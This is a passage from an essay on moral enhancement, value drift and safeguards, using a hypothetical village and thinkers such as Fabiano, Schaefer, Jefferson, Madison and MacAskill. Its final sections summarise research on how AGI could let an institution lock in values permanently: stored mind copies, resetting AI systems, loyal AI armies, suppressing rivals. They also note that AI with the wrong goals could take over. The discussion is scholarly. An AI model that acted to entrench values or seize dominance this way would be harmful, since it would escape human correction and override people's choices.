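Perhaps the village could avoid deciding whose values are better by asking how the change came about. Kelters proposes a "rationalizability requirement". An influence on someone's moral dispositions meets it fully if it shows her a genuine reason to change and she changes because of that reason, not because of the music or the speaker's charm. Most real influences meet the requirement only partly.

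Kelters illustrates this with Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he believes he shouldn't. In one version, Huck acts because he has noticed Jim's suffering. In another, he arrives late at an abolitionist meeting, misses all the speeches and gets carried away by the chanting. Kelters adds a girl, Kim, who is indifferent to slavery until a cosmic ray alters her brain. All three help Jim, but Kelters thinks the change in the Huck who noticed Jim's suffering is better in some way.

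The requirement is only one consideration among several. Kelters would tolerate using empty rhetoric on an addict if nothing else could save them, but he thinks how people change matters more if an influence is powerful, affects many people or alters important dispositions.

The researcher Nora Ammann also judges value change by how it happens, but she emphasises control more than reasons. She imagines Daniel, who finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He listens to it for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joined a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, because Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed or stopped it at any time. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a website keeps recommending videos about it, falls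 in between. Ammann regards this account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education.

The table applies both tests to three ways of making someone more cooperative.

| Method | Kelters: do reasons cause the change? | Ammann: does the person direct the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | No, if it simply makes her more willing to cooperate. Possibly, if it helps her notice other people's feelings and these then move her. | Yes, if she chooses it knowingly and can stop. No, if the council puts it in the water. |
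| Upbringing | The test doesn't apply to young children. An older child can learn from reasons that her parents show her. | Hardly at all in infancy, but increasingly as she learns to question her parents and can leave. |
| Argument | Yes, if it contains good reasons and they persuade her. No, if she merely likes the speaker. | Yes, if she can disagree and walk away. No, if a cult wears her down with it. |

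Kelters applies his test to oxytocin. Some researchers think it makes people more aware of what others feel, in which case it might help them see reasons they had missed. Others think it makes people kinder to those they feel bonded to, which has much less to do with reasons.

Both tests have gaps. Steve chose each of his pills and could have stopped at any time, so no single step seems wrong by Ammann's standard. He kept the ability to change course but lost the wish to, and the test would need to cover both. Kelters would object to Steve's pills, but a council could meet much of his requirement with one-sided truths. It could publish an accurate report of every theft by the next village and never mention a rescue. Each report would give people a genuine reason to be wary, and those reasons would be what changed their attitudes, but the villagers would end up far more hostile than the full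 facts would justify.

Ammann accepts that her test would sometimes rule out good changes. It would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. One reader objected that some good changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous, so a person might sensibly agree in advance not to turn back. Ammann took this objection seriously, but doubted that people can know what wiser versions of themselves would accept.

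Kelters's test also requires people to agree about what counts as a reason, and the founders and their descendants may disagree about exactly that. But people who disagree about morality can still partly agree about what counts as a reason. When Harriet Beecher Stowe published *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, her critics and defenders argued about whether the novel described slavery accurately. Kelters takes this to mean that both sides thought the novel should influence readers only if it was accurate.

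### The abolition of slavery

If slaveholders in 1750 had been able to ensure that their descendants kept their values, they would probably have preserved slavery. The preacher in Douglas's example was right that abolition would eventually lead to Black governors and judges, and by his own values this was a good reason to prevent abolition. If he wanted to be better only by his own conception of the good, as Fabiano recommends, he had no obvious reason to reconsider.

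Later values aren't always better. Black men in the American South voted and held office after the Civil War. Within a few decades, white politicians had taken most of this power from them, and many white voters approved. Anyone who trusted the values of 1900 over those of 1870 because they came later would have been badly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people today would naturally approve of the changes that produced their own values. If slavery had survived, people might have approved of its survival too.

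A process test does better in some ways, since it favours people who turned against slavery because they learned what it was like. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain. Such pressure isn't a moral reason, and those countries didn't direct the change themselves. This doesn't count against abolition, because both tests are about how someone's values may change, not about when others may stop him from acting on them. Forcing a slaveholder to free people stops him from wronging them without necessarily changing his dispositions, and they are entitled to freedom whether or not he comes to understand why.

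The village also could not justify preventing all change as a way to avoid illegitimate change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI developers must make sure their systems neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A council that shielded slaveholders from every account of slavery would have prevented a legitimate change, even if it never altered anyone's brain.

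The slaveholders could also have found better evidence without waiting for their descendants, because enslaved people objected to slavery all along and knew far more about it than their owners did. "Keep present values" meant keeping the values of the people in charge. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that oppressed groups have achieved much moral progress by speaking, striking and protesting for themselves, and warn that people might one day create minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it. If slaveholders had had a drug that made enslaved people love serving them, nearly everyone might have approved of slavery. That approval would have been worthless as evidence, because the drug would have removed the objections of the people who knew best what was wrong with slavery.

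## Limits built into the modification

People who are content with their altered values won't report that anything has gone wrong, so safeguards need to be in place before they take the drug. Its makers can limit drift by choosing carefully what the drug changes, by how much and for how long. They can also decide in advance who will judge whether anyone should change their values further.

### Fabiano's five requirements

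Fabiano traces the risks of deep moral enhancement to uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, how moral psychology works, and how people and societies would respond to changes in it. He concludes that an enhancement programme should meet five requirements:

1. It shouldn't cause a disaster if the moral theory behind it turns out to be wrong or incomplete.
2. It should fit the evidence about which moral traits people have and which of them technology could change.
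3. It should keep people's traits in balance.
4. It should preserve people's identities.
5. It should allow for practical effects, especially those that appear only when a whole society changes.

Fabiano thinks a theory of the virtues could meet all five. He defines virtues as traits that lead to good, and leaves open what the good is. Suppose Jim is about to take a pill that makes him pursue whatever gives everyone the largest total benefit. Under a simple utilitarian framework, he should take as much of it as that requires. If he used a virtue framework, he would first consider how the pill might affect his sense of justice, his favouritism towards his own group and his willingness to punish cheats. Sometimes the virtues conflict and the framework gives no clear answer. Fabiano counts this as an advantage, because stopping to think is safer than confidently changing people in the wrong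 direction.

He also thinks virtue theory fits the evidence best, since moral thinking draws on brain systems for emotion, memory, social perception and abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because playing chess also draws on several brain systems but has only one goal.

One critic argues that Fabiano's analysis commits him to virtue theory from the start, because he describes enhancement as a change in traits. Fabiano accepts that a utilitarian framework could be extended to cover the same considerations, though he expects it would add them only as an afterthought. His five requirements may therefore be more useful than his choice of theory, and people could apply them without being sure what virtue is.

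### Balance between traits

Balance is the requirement most relevant to self-reinforcement. Aristotle held that courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Fabiano adds that the right amount of one trait depends on the others, so slightly too much courage may do more harm in a very ambitious person. In a blog post, Fabiano warns that people who become more altruistic may be less willing to punish cheats, and that agreeable people may be more willing to obey unjust orders. So a drug that made the fishers kinder would be an improvement only if they could still get angry about cheating.

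Checking that each increase leaves a person's traits in balance would stop the runaway growth of a single trait. Before his second pill, Steve would have had to ask whether he still cared enough about injustice. But the pills also change his idea of balance. Once moral outrage seems to him too much like violence, he may think that having less of it makes him better balanced.

The village could reduce this problem by writing down an acceptable range for each trait before anyone took the drug. Fabiano doesn't suggest this, and wants the framework to stay open to revision as philosophers and scientists learn more. Openness is sensible, but if the people who revise the framework have taken the drug, the official idea of balance may drift with them.

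To measure balance, Fabiano favours social value orientations. If a graph shows the weight a person gives to her own outcomes on one axis and to other people's on the other, her orientation is the angle

θ = arctan(weight on others / weight on self)

An individualist is at 0°, someone who gives themselves and others equal weight is at 45°, and a pure altruist is at 90°. Suppose Ines starts at 45°, with a weight of 0.5 on herself and 0.5 on others. If a drug doubles the weight she puts on others and leaves the weight on herself unchanged, she moves to about 63°. Researchers could then see that she was moving toward neglecting herself.

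Fabiano would judge each orientation by the kind of society it produces, rather than call any of them best in itself. He would use simulations, like the one he built with Sandberg, to find out what those societies would be like. He suspects that making everyone highly cooperative would be a mistake, partly because most markets depend on competition.

He scores five psychological models against his requirements, giving each model between −1 and 2 points on each of seven criteria. Four of the criteria count double because he thinks failing them could lead directly to a catastrophe. The last column shows the unweighted totals.

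| Model | What it describes | Fabiano's total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social value orientations | Weight on own and others' outcomes | 13 | 8 |
| Moral development | Stages of moral reasoning from childhood onwards | 9 | 7 |
| Social good CAPS | Patterns of thought and feeling that serve good social goals | 5 | 4 |
| Character strengths | Self-described traits that match accepted virtues | 4 | 3 |
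| Big five | Self-described personality traits, such as agreeableness | 1 | 0 |

The winner leads by four points on Fabiano's weighting but by only one if all the criteria count equally. Despite its lead, he gives it zero points for preserving identity and accepts that it leaves out group membership. Ines could therefore stay at exactly 45° towards her neighbours while becoming hostile to the next village. Researchers have proposed adding a third dimension to capture this. Fabiano thinks technology could probably alter people's orientations, but this may be difficult, since citalopram mostly left the balance between self and others unchanged.

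### Identity as a limit

Fabiano wants people to remain psychologically connected to their earlier selves by keeping many of their memories, intentions and values. He thinks enhancing virtue would normally preserve that connection. In experiments he cites, people tended to see virtuous behaviour as coming from someone's "true self", and thought moral improvement did less damage to identity than a similar moral decline.

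But these experiments show only how people describe changes they already consider good. If a village came to admire extreme peacefulness, its people might say that Steve's last pill had brought out the real Steve. Fabiano also cites a study concluding that morality is the most central part of a person's identity. If so, changing someone's morality seems to be a greater threat to their identity than most other kinds of modification.

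Several critics have replied to Fabiano that enhancing virtues may fail to preserve identity and could even damage it, citing evidence that moral enhancement technologies may do such harm. They also appeal to habituation, the idea that people acquire virtues by practising them. If Ines becomes fair through years of dividing catches with her crew, she can remember how and why she changed, and that history connects her old self to her new one. She would have no such history if an injection made her fair overnight.

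The critics also draw on Farah Focquaert and Martje Schermer, who prefer enhancement in which people take an active part. They would warn people beforehand about upsetting changes and counsel them afterwards, so that people could fit the changes into their life stories, perhaps by making amends for what they had done. Gaus, in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, objects that such participation is "either rare or worthless". Counselling could also make drift harder to notice. Steve, for example, might use it to explain the loss of his outrage as just part of growing up.

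Drugs could still play a part even if moral dispositions need practice. Fabiano suggests that someone might become courageous through a series of drugs combined with time in moderately risky surroundings where courage is rewarded. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* quotes a similar proposal by Earp and colleagues, who want drugs to help people learn morally without determining what they become. The need for practice would probably slow any runaway change. If it took Ines a year of practice to turn each dose into a settled habit, she and her friends would have a year to object. But the habit might remain after she stopped taking the drug, which would make a mistake harder to undo.

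Protecting identity does little to stop slow drift. Fabiano counts a person as surviving if each stage of her life is closely enough connected to the next. Suppose each pill leaves 95% of someone's remaining original values intact. After 50 pills she keeps only about 8% of them (0.95⁵⁰), even though no single pill changed her much. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, several writers consider drastic changes of identity problematic but think mild or moderate ones need not be. A rule based on that view would forbid a single dose that transformed her but permit all 50 pills.

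The same rule would be too strict in other cases. Fabiano accepts that a drug which gave a psychopath full moral capacity might abruptly cut him off from his former self, yet most people would think it had done him good. Fabiano therefore doesn't place identity above other values. The village could treat a large loss of identity as a reason to investigate, without banning every drug that causes it.

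### Improving reasoning instead of values

Anyone who tries to make people more altruistic or more just has to decide how much of each trait is right. Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, thinks nobody knows enough to do this for a whole society. He calls an enhancement direct if it aims to bring people into line with what the enhancer believes is morally correct, and indirect if it aims to make people better at reaching correct moral views and acting on them, without specifying those views.

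Schaefer's case against direct enhancement comes from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. People make moral mistakes, and they need others who disagree with them to discover those mistakes. A large programme of direct enhancement would reduce disagreement, so it would threaten the means of correcting its own errors. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who was wise by most standards but persecuted Christians because he thought society depended on shared beliefs.

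Schaefer would instead help people to reason logically, understand moral concepts clearly and avoid biases such as favouring evidence for what they already believe. A council that picked a reasoning drug because it tends to make people altruistic would be cheating, since it would still be choosing the conclusion. Schaefer also mentions John Harris's suggestion that better factual beliefs can improve moral judgements. If the fishers disagree about the catch limit partly because nobody knows how many fish are in the bay, an accurate count might help more than any drug.

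Some indirect methods don't require a drug. In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement* (2014), Schaefer concludes that ordinary, non-moral education is one of the best moral enhancers people already have. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* favours an artificial assistant modelled on Socrates. *Rage against the authority machines* notes that merely conforming to moral advice doesn't make someone a better moral agent, a problem that a Socratic assistant could avoid.

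Indirect enhancement would prevent one important kind of drift, because the council would no longer copy its moral errors into everyone else. The villagers would still disagree, so their errors would partly cancel out, and some would probably object to any bad proposal. If their values did change, it would often be through reasoned revision rather than drift.

It doesn't fully escape the problem, though. Schaefer also wants to reduce weakness of will, and would let people use direct enhancement on themselves to bring their desires into line with their considered judgements. He says this would leave those judgements unchanged. But Steve did this when he took a pill to suppress violent urges he already disapproved of, and the pill changed his judgement too. Letting people enhance themselves therefore lets the loop start again.

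Strengthening people's will is also risky if their judgements are wrong. With a stronger will, Huckleberry Finn would have turned Jim in. Schaefer replies that such cases are unusual, and that considered judgements are generally more reliable than the impulses that override them. That may be true of most people who fail to give to charity. But in a society where nearly everyone thinks slavery is right, a drug against weakness of will would make people more likely to return runaway slaves.

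Even the choice of what to improve isn't completely neutral. Schaefer accepts that some religious believers, and philosophers who think that certain contradictions are true, would reject parts of his account of good reasoning. A drug might also make people trust arguments so much that they ignored their sympathies, and then wanted a stronger dose. Schaefer adds that the enhancers would have to rely on their own values to check whether people's values had improved, and that this would make the enhancement direct. They could therefore test only whether people were reasoning better, and the villagers would have to accept that they might never know whether the programme had made anyone morally better.

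### Choosing where to stop before starting

Gandhi was willing to take five pills that each made him 1% less reluctant to kill, but he needed a way to refuse the sixth. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander suggests he could swear an oath beforehand. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than five.

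Alexander calls this a Schelling fence. A Schelling point is an option that people can agree on because it stands out, as when two friends who have lost each other in a city both go to the main station. It becomes a fence when people credibly commit in advance to defending it.

Gandhi has to make the arrangement before his first pill. After the fifth, he would still be willing to make the same kind of arrangement, but he would want the friend to enforce a limit of ten. In the peace-weight example, a binding limit of one pill leaves the person at 0.60, where he originally wanted to be. After that pill, he would choose a limit that let him reach 0.68.

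An obvious limit works better. Alexander describes playing a computer game when he wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and they seem worth it again at 12:10. He does better if he sees the choice as between stopping at midnight and playing all night. Similarly, "no second dose" is probably easier to defend than "no sixth dose", because someone who has taken five can easily ask what harm one more would do.

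Groups also need fixed limits. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and a 49% minority of atheists who hate religion. The religious groups can outvote the atheists if they defend one another. But if they let the atheists ban three religions, and the banned groups no longer count, the atheists outnumber the rest by 49 to 48 and can ban any of them. Villagers who dislike a strong drug might similarly let their quarrelsome neighbours take a mild one, and later find that those neighbours no longer help them vote against the strong one.

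A penalty can limit the modification only if it still matters to the person after the change. Suppose Steve's friend threatened to destroy money that Steve had set aside for famine relief. The threat would weaken as the pills made Steve care less about poverty. The friend would also have to stay off the pills, or he might become too sympathetic to carry out the threat.

The people who place the fence have no experience of the drug, so they have to guess where it should go. If they allow too little change, they may block a real improvement. Gandhi's children also aren't bound by his oath, so a village that wanted to restrain later generations would need something more like a constitution.

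### Drugs that wear off

Fabiano's story about Steve suggests a reason to rely on temporary drugs, though Fabiano doesn't propose this himself. Steve never wanted the antidote because he was still under the influence of the pills when he considered it. If their effects had worn off after a year, he would have gone back to his old values without having to choose to, and could then have used those values to decide whether to take another course.

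The gap between courses is essential because if Steve could renew the drug while it was still working, he would make each decision to renew under the influence of his altered values, and the expiry date would make almost no difference. A drug that shaped someone's friendships and habits might need a much longer gap than the two weeks that Tse and Bond allowed for citalopram.

Someone who has just come off the drug is also unusually well placed to assess its effects, because she has the experience that Douglas thinks makes later people better judges but no longer has the altered motives that worry Fabiano. Her memories may still be misleading, since she may remember how calm she felt but forget what she stopped noticing.

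Expiry works badly if part of the effect remains. Suppose each course raises cooperativeness by 0.10, and a tenth of that increase remains as habit. After ten courses, the remaining increases total 0.10, as much as one permanent dose would have produced. Effects on children are a more serious problem. If Ines takes the drug throughout her daughter's childhood, its influence on the daughter's upbringing lasts after the drug wears off. This safeguard also wouldn't work for inherited genetic changes.

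Stopping can also be dangerous. If the drug is all that keeps the two villages from fighting, a month without it might start a war. The villages could avoid this by having only a few people stop at a time.

### Small steps

Small steps should limit the damage from surprises. Suppose the village wants to raise its cooperativeness by one unit, and any dose typically misses its target by half the size of the dose. One large dose would typically miss by 0.5. Ten doses of 0.1 with independent errors would typically miss by a total of about 0.16 (0.05 × √10). If the villagers also measured the result after each dose and adjusted the next one, they would typically miss by about 0.05, because every error but the last would be corrected.

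These figures depend on the villagers noticing errors in time. If all ten doses had the same fault and nobody measured anything, the errors would add up to 0.5 again. If a drug given every year took 20 years to show its worst effects, the villagers would have taken 20 doses before they got their first warning.

Small steps also make self-reinforcement more dangerous, since Gandhi took pills one at a time that he would have refused as a single dose. The village could guard against this by comparing the result of each step with a written description of what it wanted at the start, not just with the previous step. The comparison would show when Gandhi had become 10% less reluctant to kill than the original target, even if the last 1% had seemed harmless. This too is an inference from Alexander's story, not his own proposal. It works only if somebody still cares about the original target.

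### Judges who have not taken the drug

Both stories imply that the village should ask people who haven't taken the drug to approve each further step. Like the council that drugged the young crews, they could stop a self-reinforcing change or insist on reversing a mistake. Leaving some people unaltered would also preserve variety, which helps a society recover from errors.

Approval from people who are not on the drug could be much better evidence than approval from people who are. Suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad, and untreated judges would approve 70% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. Their approval should raise the council's confidence that the change is good from 50% to 78%. Using the earlier figures for treated villagers, adding the villagers' independent approval would raise it only to 79%.

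The judges would need full records and the power to say no. The village should choose them by lot rather than rely on volunteers, because people who refuse a cooperation drug may be unusually selfish or suspicious. Even then, the judges might gradually adopt their neighbours' values by ordinary means, or they might be wrong from the start. A panel of unaltered slaveholders could have rejected every drug that would have made them sympathise with the people they enslaved. This is a reason to include outsiders affected by the villagers' decisions, such as fishers from the next village.

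A permanent group of unaltered judges would come uncomfortably close to Lewis's Conditioners. If the drug wears off, the village could avoid this by rotating the job. Each year, a different fifth of the adults could stop taking the drug, wait for its effects to fade and then vote on what to do next. After the first few years, nearly all the judges would remember what being on the drug was like.

Rotation would become less effective over the generations. People who grew up with treated parents may never have held the founders' values, so they wouldn't return to those values when they stopped taking the drug. And if most villagers came to see the judges as a nuisance, the village could vote to abolish them.

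## Limits set by institutions, and the risk of fixing values for good

The founders could protect the untreated judges by writing them into an entrenched constitution, one that is harder to change than ordinary law. Entrenchment can slow value drift, but it protects bad rules as well as good ones. Some writers think advanced AI could let people entrench their values for millions of years.

### Supermajorities and expiry dates

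Suppose the village requires 67 votes out of 100 before it adopts a stronger drug. In the earlier example, one round of the weaker drug raised support for the stronger one from 45 votes to 51. If each further round added six more, supporters would need four rounds instead of one. A supermajority requirement gives opponents more time to notice the trend but doesn't stop it.

A supermajority rule can also make drift harder to undo. If the village has adopted a drug permanently and needs 67 votes to repeal it, any 34 supporters can keep it going. Adding a sunset clause, under which the programme expires after a fixed term unless 67 people vote to renew it, lets any 34 opponents end it instead. The drawback is that 34 quarrelsome people could end a programme that was preventing a war.

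### Whether one generation may bind another

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years. He held that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not burden it with obligations for those who come later. To work out how long a generation's authority lasts, he used a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. He calculated that half of the people over 21 alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are dead, and he wrote that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

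Jefferson thought that letting later people repeal a law was a poor substitute for having it expire, because people can't easily assemble, factions capture councils and bribes corrupt their members. His argument is stronger for moral modification, since a law that changes people's dispositions may also remove their wish to repeal it. Contented villagers could still renew the programme when it expired, so a sunset clause would work better if only people who had come off the drug could vote on renewal.

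His figure of 19 years fits modification less well, because he assumed that majorities change as people die. A drug could create a new majority within a year without anyone dying. The village should therefore set the term by how quickly the drug changes people.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea was a great one but would work badly. He argued that a government renewed so often would lose the respect that age brings, encourage factions, and perhaps leave the country with no government for a while. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry, and once they lapsed, people who wanted their old rights back would fight those who wanted new arrangements.

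Madison also objected to the principle. The dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and he thought people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A debt that paid for repelling an invasion, for example, benefits people not yet born. In the Federalist Society video *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman extends this argument to the American Constitution.

The practical objections to letting all laws lapse are strong, but they are much weaker against ending one drug programme, which would leave the courts and property rights in place. The argument about improvements is harder to apply. If the founders' drug brought peace, their descendants benefit from it, as they would from a harbour wall. But unlike a harbour wall, the drug may affect how the descendants judge it.

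Madison's own solution was tacit assent, by which established laws bind people who haven't objected to them. Without it, he thought, everyone who came of age would have to agree expressly to majority rule before a majority could bind them. This is reasonable for ordinary laws, but silence means little if the law itself has made people less inclined to object. Madison would still have liked legislators to treat Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on the burdens they place on their successors, though he had little hope that they would. For the village, such a curb might mean that laws on modification expire unless renewed, while most other laws stay in force until repealed.

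### Dividing authority and allowing refusal

The village could also divide authority over modification, so that one body might choose the drugs, another test them and a third decide who may take them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends a similar arrangement for military AI, with several suppliers, oversight by more than one branch of government, and enough transparency for outsiders to notice problems.

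Suppose all three bodies must approve a drug, and each independently has a 30% chance of approving a harmful one. The chance that all three do so is under 3%. If their members have all taken the same earlier drug and therefore make the same mistakes, the chance rises to 30%. Even when the bodies judge independently, requiring all three to approve also blocks good drugs. If each body would approve a good drug 80% of the time, only about half of the good drugs would get through.

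A right against being modified would let one person refuse what everyone else had approved. Ines could refuse to have her temper softened even if 99 neighbours voted for it, and the village would keep some unaltered people who could help judge later changes. The right wouldn't restrain someone like Steve, who asks for every pill, and it wouldn't protect infants unless somebody could exercise it for them. The village might therefore forbid lasting changes to children's moral dispositions until they were old enough to consent, with an exception for serious disease. Courts would have to enforce the ban against parents as well as the council. They would also have to protect adults who refused a drug from losing their jobs, or the right to refuse would have little effect.

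### When the people running the institutions have changed

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that people might obey laws only where social norms support them. A constitution could therefore survive on paper after the villagers stopped caring about it. Suppose the founders banned drugs that do "serious harm", and would have counted the loss of moral outrage as such. A later judge who sees outrage as a kind of violence could, in good faith, approve a drug that removes it, without any change to the constitution's wording.

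However, institutions don't always change when opinion does. Schmidt and Barrett observe that working institutions tend to reproduce themselves, and that the American Constitution still constrains what people decide today. They also describe Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that inclusive economies often produce inclusive politics, which then make the economy more inclusive. Where a small elite extracts the wealth, the economy and politics can instead make each other less inclusive. So good institutions might help keep the villagers' dispositions near where they started, but probably only if they influence people more than the drugs do.

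Founders who didn't want to take that chance would need guardians whose values never changed.

### MacAskill on lock-in

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill discussed the dangers of "value lock-in", an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, last for an extremely long time. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* gives a world government and a dominant AI with fixed rules as examples. Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* uses the book's image of molten glass to explain its advice, which is to keep the glass fluid because later generations will probably have more insight than the present one.

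In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill calls "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. Rulers who could change society but never want to would have much the same effect. He prefers to ask whether an event has persistent path-dependent effects, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the expected value of the future.

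In the definition he considers best, from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a feature of the future becomes locked in when the range of likely long-run outcomes shrinks a great deal. Suppose the village's descendants might end up with any of 100 moral codes, and after some event only three remain at all likely. That would be lock-in even if people went on switching between the three.

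A common objection is that the effects of present choices will fade, as early errors do in a model with a fixed anchor, because no past ruler has made a society's values permanent. MacAskill replies that values could still settle after a long period of change, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. He thinks several things that have kept societies changing could soon disappear.

| What has kept societies changing | What might remove it |
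|---|---|
| Rulers die | Longer lives, or digital minds that don't age |
| Children differ from their parents | The power to choose children's preferences |
| People change their minds | Self-modification that makes a belief unshakeable |
| Officials betray or reinterpret rules | AI that enforces the original rules |
| New inventions upset the balance of power | A point at which people have invented nearly everything |
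| Rivals compete and conquer | One dominant power, or territory that is easy to defend |

Choosing children's preferences may be the most important of these for value drift. MacAskill points out that a dictator who could design his subjects to love him wouldn't need to spy on them. A well-meaning democracy could face a milder version of this problem if parents ensured that their children shared the moral norms of the day, as in the model of perfect parental control. MacAskill compares this to Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die. If moral progress also depends on new people starting afresh, choosing their preferences could end it.

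The evidence on rulers' deaths is mixed. Finnveden and his colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people stopped ageing. Ending ageing might therefore do little by itself to prolong dictators' rule, though it could matter more if they had also removed the other threats to their power.

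Settling space might make an early distribution of power permanent, even if no one controls people's values. MacAskill suggests that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

He also thinks permanent control needn't begin with permanent technology. A world government might first secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the chance of failure keeps falling from one stage to the next. If that chance stays at 10%, the government has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

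MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and much of it depends on his expectation that AI will soon cause explosive technological progress.

### How AI could preserve values

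Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in more detail how an institution could keep its values for so long. They assume that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The institution would then have to preserve its values, act on them faithfully and prevent anyone from overthrowing it.

Preserving the founders' values would be the easiest part. The founders might store digital copies of their own minds, or an AI that had discussed thousands of cases with them, and later generations could consult these about cases that nobody imagined when the constitution was written. Computers can correct copying errors by comparing several copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With five copies,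 this falls to about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in distant places would protect them from fires and earthquakes.

Acting on the values is harder because an AI system must keep learning about the world, and learning might change its goals. The institution could therefore reset its systems often to versions it had already tested. In a difficult case, it could start up unused copies of the original mind, present the facts to each in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the Constitution.

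When each generation of villagers copied the one before with a typical error of 0.1, the spread of possible outcomes reached 1.0 after 100 generations. If every new judge is instead copied directly from the original, errors don't accumulate, and the spread stays at 0.1.

To avoid being overthrown, the institution would need to start with military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber its opponents, and stop anyone else from making powerful weapons or settling space without permission. MacAskill adds that two countries could use the same methods to enforce a permanent treaty, as long as each could check the other's AI systems.

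Finnveden and his colleagues consider the arguments about storage and security solid, but are less certain that AI systems would remain faithful. Leaving aside the risk of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, since an institution could keep a society stable that long by stopping all progress.

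### Doubts about permanent values

Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his colleagues reply that a dominant institution could take its time and use inefficient methods, because it wouldn't have to compete with less careful developers. They add that if people never solve the problem, AI systems with the wrong goals will probably take over, which would be a disaster but not an example of people preserving their own values.

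It is also hard to tell drift from learning. Suppose slaveholders in 1750 had stored copies of their minds to serve as judges. After years of reading testimony from enslaved people, one copy might conclude that slavery was wrong. An unused copy might reject this conclusion and report that the first had drifted. The safeguard would then have blocked a reasoned revision that people should want. Finnveden and his colleagues admit that their methods could prevent both good and bad changes, and that a sufficiently fearful institution might stop philosophical progress altogether.

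They also claim only that such institutions are feasible. Perhaps almost nobody would build one that they couldn't later change, or careful thinkers might mostly converge on similar values. MacAskill thinks attempts are fairly likely, because rulers have so often tried to suppress rival beliefs. In the 13th century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But permanent power is much harder to get than to want, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years.

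In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own argument that this century may be the most important ever, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". One commenter in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* doubts that a single culture could dominate many star systems, since messages can't travel faster than light and distant settlements would drift apart. This is a good objection to a culture that depends on regular contact, but a weaker one to settlements that each carry the same stored minds, which could stay alike without exchanging messages. Even if the settlements did drift apart, the first settlers might still have decided who owned each star.

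### Deciding now or leaving it to later generations

People who fear lock-in may want to leave irreversible decisions to their successors, who will know more but may also have different values. Suppose the village must eventually decide whether to make an inherited genetic change to its children's moral dispositions. The founders can decide now, or each generation can pass the decision to the next.

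Let the founders' loss be the expected squared distance between the level of cooperativeness the village chooses and the level they would choose if they kept their own values and knew all the facts. Ignorance contributes 0.16 at first, and research halves this in every generation. Random drift in values adds 0.02 per generation. If the village waits n generations, the total loss is

0.16 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.02n

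| Generations waited | Loss from ignorance | Loss from drift | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The founders do best if the village waits two or three generations. Waiting another generation is worthwhile as long as it reduces ignorance by more than it increases drift. The village should wait four or five generations if drift adds only 0.005 per generation, but only one if it adds 0.05. If drift adds 0.10, the founders should decide at once.

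These totals count every change in values as a loss. If half of the change is moral learning that the founders would accept, the loss from drift falls to 0.01 per generation, and the best waiting time rises to three or four generations. So Douglas's view that later people are often better judges is a reason to wait, while Fabiano's fear that modification will bias them is a reason to decide sooner.

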